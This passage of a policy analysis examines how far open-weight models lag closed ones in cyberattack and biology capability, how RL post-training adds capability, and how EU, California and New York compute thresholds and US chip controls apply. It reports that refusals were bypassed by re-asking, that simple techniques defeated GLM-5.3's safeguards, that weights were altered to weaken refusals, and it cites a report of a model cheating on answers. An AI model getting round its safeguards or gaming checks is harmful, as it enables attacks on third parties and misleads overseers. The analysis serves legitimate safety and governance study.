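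A small token budget doesn't necessarily distort the lag, because closed models benefit from more tokens too. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. Tests can also become too easy for the leading models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest short-format tasks even under the lower limit. Once the leading models score close to 100%, a less capable model can get nearly the same score and appear to have caught up.

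More tokens also can't get a model past a step it never manages. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. At list prices, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got through the later steps.

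The software around the model, called the harness, also matters. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the harness, not the choice of model. The tests involved finding one common type of flaw in web applications, which is easier than exploiting it. But a good harness takes ordinary engineering and no training, so an attacker would probably build one before paying for RL.

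### Removing safeguards is cheap

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that serve a model from their own computers can also monitor users and ban them. Developers can't monitor or ban people who run published weights themselves, so the only one of these safeguards left is the training, which anyone with the weights can usually undo. AISI's tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

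Z.ai made more effort with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and it could still do most of its normal work, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its results agree with those of Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model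 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

Removing safeguards gives a user access to abilities the model already has. Removing them takes little compute, so every state that can run an open model should assume its rivals can run it without refusals. Adding new abilities requires the tasks, checkers and chips described in earlier sections, and may not succeed.

### GLM-5.3 and the addition of capability

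The best evidence that post-training can add dangerous capability comes from Z.ai, which says in *GLM-5.3* (GLM-5-Team, 2026) that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. The table gives Z.ai's own figures for three cyber benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and the other two measure progress towards a working exploit.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
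|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

In about two months, the score on ExploitBench more than doubled and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved more than tripled. Z.ai's figure for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench agrees with CAISI's, which makes the rest of that row easier to believe. GLM-5.3 also did well in Anthropic's tests. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, it produced a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, Dennison had said that no open model was close to Mythos at this.

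Z.ai calls the improvement "emergent" and says cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese developers as deliberately fine-tuning their models for cyber tasks. If Z.ai is right, a state or company that trains a model only to write software could unintentionally make it better at hacking.

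These results don't settle whether RL taught the model something new or made rare successes common. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked 4% of 100 programs and GLM-5.2 hijacked none, but 100 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1% or 2%. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker when each attempt is cheap and success is easy to check, but it matters when choosing a base model to train. Irregular found that memorized training code played a part in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 bug-finding runs it examined. Some of the model's apparent skill on open-source software may therefore be knowledge of that code, and it may do worse on private code that wasn't in its training data.

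GLM-5.3 still had clear limits. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result for an open model in Irregular's testing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, according to Z.ai's own figures.

### Why biology is different

RL works less easily in biology because checking answers by experiment is slow. If a laboratory had to test each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts and could run 10,000 experiments a week, scoring them would take about ten years. A developer can instead reward correct answers to written questions or have experts and models grade plans. This can improve a model's advice, but a good grade doesn't show that the advice would work in a laboratory or that an inexperienced person could follow it. Biology also depends heavily on specialised facts, which models learn inefficiently through RL.

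Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined developer could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They removed the model's tendency to refuse and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they ran RL on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they ran RL on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

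Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released nearly four months earlier. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known threats. The trained gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

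OpenAI has far more experience with RL than most governments, so its failure to get gpt-oss past o3 is meaningful evidence. But it had an interest in releasing the model, and it had filtered some hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data, which other developers may not do. The base model is also old now. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, and the open model Kimi K2.6 has since passed GPT-5 in general ability. We can therefore no longer rely on the gpt-oss result for the best open models, though K2.6's general ability doesn't prove that it is dangerous in biology.

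Comparing each new model with existing open ones can also miss gradual increases in capability. Ten releases in a row can each look acceptable because each adds only a little to what people can already download, but the tenth can still be far beyond a threshold that the first was well below.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the problem during pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using an automated filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

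The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected only by existing post-training methods. A developer can't recover knowledge that the base model lacks just by removing refusals.

The attack was small by a government's standards. By the 6ND formula, it took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or ten hours on a single H800 at 35% utilisation, which would cost about $20. A state could spend a million times as much, hire biologists to collect the text, and use a larger model that learns more from each document. The team also found that filtered models could use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore probably protects better against individuals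 with little expertise than against a state that already employs experts.

Filtering pretraining data also works only for models that nobody has pretrained yet, and it would be much harder to apply to hacking. Knowing how programs fail is part of knowing how to write them, so a filter strict enough to make a model useless to hackers would probably make it a poor programmer too.

There is little public evidence on the biological abilities of newer open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but this measures its safeguards, not the quality of its answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that frontier models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Open models have probably gained at least some of this ability, although AISI cautions that its estimate of how far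 they lag in cyber can't be applied to other fields. Nobody has published a test of a 2026 open model that settles whether RL could take it past a biological threshold.

### How much post-training adds to a download

One view is that post-training spreads dangerous capability to many states. They can download a strong base model, most can rent enough chips, and GLM-5.3 is evidence that post-training can make the same base much better at building exploits. The opposing view is that publishing the weights has already spread this capability. A state with a suitable server can run GLM-5.3 without refusals today, and by the time it has improved the model, the next open model may offer the same ability for free.

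On cyber, the second view is closer to the truth as long as open models are released often. Suppose a state wants to raise GLM-5.3's score on the Cyber ECI from 160 to 165, the score of Mythos Preview. Closed models rose from 157 (GPT-5.4) in March to 171 in September, a little over two points a month. If open models improve at the same average rate, they will gain those five points in about two months, roughly the time Cursor took to build Composer 2. Similarly, a state that started from GLM-5.2 in June would have wasted its money unless it beat an experienced developer, because Z.ai published the improved model in August.

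Post-training becomes more valuable if releases slow down or strong developers stop publishing their weights. With a year between good open models, the same project could put a state ten months ahead of the best model anyone can download. AISI and CAISI can test a public model and warn defenders, but a security service that improves one privately will keep the result secret, and it may have better practice tasks than any company. Few states would need post-training to gain a basic offensive ability. Those most able to do it already have chips, engineers and probably skilled hackers, so they would mainly gain speed and scale.

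In biology there is less reason to think that post-training itself makes open weights dangerous. RL added little in the gpt-oss study, and slow experiments remain an obstacle. The greater concern is that a future base model will already contain enough knowledge to be dangerous once someone removes its refusals, which would take very little post-training.

According to Epoch AI, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents, despite wider access. But GLM-5.3 had been out for only about a month by the second poll, and surveys of individuals would miss espionage and most attacks on companies. Open models also help defenders. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have the same tools as the few organisations admitted to Anthropic's programme. A volunteer can use GLM-5.3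 to find a flaw and write the fix, but an attacker can use the same weights to start writing an exploit as soon as the fix is public.

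## What compute thresholds and export controls count

Several governments have passed laws for the most capable AI models, and most of these laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. A developer that starts from an open base model may do little or no pretraining. Whether a law covers that developer depends on the threshold and on whether the law counts post-training and pretraining done by someone else.

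### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute became the test partly because the Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose. Compute combines the number of parameters and training examples in a single figure, much as the 6ND formula does, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. They also plan their compute before a large run, so they usually know in advance whether they will cross a threshold. Once they know they will, the Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has not finished.

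Compute also used to be a good guide to capability. Ord (2025) describes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* how models improved fairly predictably with more compute, which let regulators use a threshold to cover a handful of the strongest systems and leave the rest of the industry alone.

Training compute is now less closely linked to capability. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its training compute, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability and says its approach may change.

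### A test case

Suppose a company downloads an open base model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then uses three times as much compute, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, on post-training, for a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cursor did roughly this with Composer 2, if its statement about the base model's share of the compute is right. At $2 per H800-hour and 10% utilisation, the post-training costs about $84 million. The hypothetical company then sells access to the model in the EU, California and New York.

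### The EU's two tests

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change qualifies if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the test case, a third is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company used nine times that, so it counts as a provider.

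The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines include the compute that produced them. The test case therefore totals 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and the post-training alone would have been enough to trigger the presumption. The company has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Releasing the model under an open-source licence does not exempt the company from these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

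The company could use benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission treats the level of the most advanced models as rising over time, so a follower several months behind the frontier might have a reasonable case.

How much RL compute counts depends on the test. For the systemic-risk threshold, developers should include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, which would seem to cover failed rollouts. The one-third test for a base model without systemic risk counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. If generating rollouts falls outside that definition, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of RL drops to about 1.1 × 10^25 under the 8N formula, still far above a third of the base model's compute.

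Compute thresholds exclude model evaluations, experiments that only informed staff, and the training of separate reward models. They also exclude the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, so a small model can learn a great deal from a frontier model and remain far below every threshold.

The two EU tests can also both miss a model whose total training compute exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 2.5 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. The first company's model is below the threshold, and the second company isn't normally a provider because its modification used less than a third of the original compute. The same can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate the modified model as a systemic risk because of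 its capabilities, but neither company would have had to notify the Commission.

Most people who adapt open models use far less compute than the one-third threshold. The earlier example of 3 × 10^23 FLOP of RL would be 6% of the base in the test case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. That is sensible for a company adapting a model to its own documents, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone who removes the refusals from a strong open model and republishes it uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that this significantly changes the model's systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines are not binding, so the courts have the final say.

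### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. Even with all its post-training counted, the test case reaches only a fifth of that threshold, so the law doesn't apply to it.

For the same base to reach 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to add 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 times what the original developer used. Reaching the threshold also costs more with RL, because RL can run at lower hardware utilisation. At 35% utilisation, which is typical of pretraining, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, compared with about $560 million at 10%. A company that relies on RL can therefore spend three and a half times as much as one that relies on pretraining before California's law applies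 to it.

The wording leaves some doubt about who is responsible when one company pretrains a model and another post-trains it. The definition of a frontier model includes compute from the original run, but a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. If a company added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to an open base model that took 9 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model, but the company might not be a frontier developer. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets New York's matching definition as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but this doesn't settle whether a company that retrains the weights is covered.

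Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report how they assessed each new model. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Cursor's revenue was reportedly above the $500 million threshold before SpaceX bought it, but on the earlier estimates even Composer 2.5 was below the compute threshold. The larger model that Cursor then began training with SpaceXAI would be above it.

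The legislature knew about this limitation. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for modified models. According to another Assembly analysis, that threshold would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. It would not have applied to the test case, which uses half as much compute for post-training and whose base model was never covered.

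The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. If the company in the test case had trained on a frontier model's outputs, its model might have fallen under the distillation rule. The law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, but an $84 million run plus failed attempts and experiments would probably exceed that.

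New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the cost tests with California's definitions and $500 million revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later fine-tuning and RL but no longer mentions distillation. The distillation provision was the only one that might have covered a follower learning from a stronger model.

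| Rule | Threshold | Test case | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, provider by modification | One-third of the base, 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP in total | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations in total | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in total | 2 × 10^25 | No |

### Export controls on weights and chips

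The US briefly planned to control model weights as well as chips. In January 2025 BIS published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply.

The exemption was hard to avoid, since a licence can't control a file that anyone can already download. But it left foreign developers free to download open weights, add their own RL and end up with a strong model without importing any closed weights. The test case would also have been well below the threshold. The rule mainly protected the leading American developers' best models, which matters if a better base model raises the limit on what RL can achieve.

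The BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 limits remote access to chips according to their peak speed, whatever the customer uses them for, so RL and inference use up the allowance just as pretraining does. Chip controls restrict RL more than pretraining because chips spend more time waiting during RL, and a limit on chips counts that time, while a FLOP threshold counts only the operations they perform. At 10% utilisation, a Chinese company that stayed within the limit would need more than six years to do the post-training in the test case.

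Ord expects chip export controls, checks on cloud customers and data centre monitoring to become less effective as inference grows in importance, because many smaller sites can supply it. The November rule counts linked data centres together, but officials must first find out that the sites are linked.

Peak speed is also a poor measure of inference capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of world capacity imply that, at the same total peak speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.7 times as much inference as other chips do on average. Two data centres at the same legal limit could therefore differ by that much in how many agents they can run. A state that needs only a few successful cyberattacks can run an open model on one or a few eight-chip servers, far below the limit of about 750 H100s.

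### Ord's two scenarios

Ord argues that the effect on governance depends on whether developers use extra inference mainly to serve the finished model or to train the next one.

In the first scenario, pretrained models stay at about GPT-5's level, and most further progress comes from letting them compute longer when they are used. Stolen or published weights then lose much of their value, except to someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as obtaining information for a biological weapon. Ord points out that more models would be good enough for that purpose. He also sees an advantage for governments, because the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, so officials and safety researchers could study them before they changed the economy.

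Training thresholds would become less informative in this scenario. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the inference. The test case needs a much smaller increase because it is only a factor of five below California's threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, about ten times the inference would make up the difference, or 25 times if the exchange rate is at the unfavourable end of the range he relied on. Either increase would cost little if limited to a few important tasks, although extra inference works much better on some tasks than on others.

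In the second scenario, developers use the extra inference for training. A model that reasons at length can write and check better training data, which might make larger pretraining runs worthwhile again. Developers could also repeat the cycle used to train AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A network suggested moves, a search program used it thousands of times to look ahead, and the network then learned to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days the program had an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network reached 3,055.

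RL on reasoning is a milder version of the same idea, since it makes successes that once took many attempts more likely on the first attempt. Ord doesn't know whether the full cycle would work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had seen no company succeed with it. If it did work, it would favour whoever has the most chips, because each round takes a lot of inference. A newcomer with a downloaded base model could run the same cycle, but more slowly.

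Training thresholds would still measure this kind of progress, because inference during training counts as training compute. Ord worries that a company could greatly improve its best model before releasing it, without anyone outside knowing. The EU's duties depend on the model reaching the EU market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap a little, because they require early notification and cover some internal uses, such as processes essential to a service the company sells. California goes further by requiring large developers above its threshold to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

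The two scenarios can happen together, and the evidence from 2026 points to both. SemiAnalysis projects post-training at more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, with much of it probably used to generate rollouts. The cyber tests show that larger token budgets greatly increase what a finished model can do.

### Keeping a threshold and adding other tests

Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should give up compute thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with large amounts of both. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute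 thresholds are clear enough that few alternatives would do as well on both.

A high compute threshold makes most sense as a first filter for finding new dangers. The leading developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, and tests of their models can warn everyone else. But open models with the same capability tend to follow within months, and anyone can download them. California's and New York's laws will often apply to the first model with a dangerous capability but not to the open model that spreads it. They might not apply even to the first model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, the best model of August 2025, used only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below both laws' thresholds.

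A common suggestion for closing this gap is to count all compute, including the base model's. The EU, California and New York already do this in some form, but they reach different answers in the test case because the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover the test case but miss most of the strong open models of early 2026, which used about half that much compute.

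Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would cover the test case and nearly every strong open model. It would also cover a university laboratory that did a short RL run on DeepSeek-V3's base, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Ord warns that the added complexity would reduce the clarity that makes thresholds useful.

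Governments could also regulate companies instead of individual models, which could help with models that a developer never releases. The $500 million revenue test partly does this, but revenue is a poor guide to a newcomer's abilities because a start-up or state laboratory can spend heavily on training before it sells anything. New York's original test of total compute spending would have worked better for such developers, though it applied only to those that had trained a frontier model.

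Testing capabilities directly is the most obvious replacement for compute thresholds, because regulators care about capability. Ord notes that the EU could move towards such testing under its existing law, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, whereas SB 53 gives California no such power. The tests would need generous inference budgets, because a model can look much weaker under a small token limit, as happened in the Lyptus study. Ord points out that the code of practice for the EU's general-purpose AI rules already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

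Capability tests can't easily replace thresholds altogether. Open weights can't be withdrawn once published, so the test has to come first, and a regulator needs a simple way to decide who must run it. A compute threshold can do this if it is low enough to include strong open models and the test is cheap enough for developers whose models turn out to be harmless. This would still work only for developers that want to sell or publish in a regulated market. An intelligence service that trains a downloaded model for its own use has no reason to notify anyone, and of the rules described here, only chip controls are likely to hinder it.
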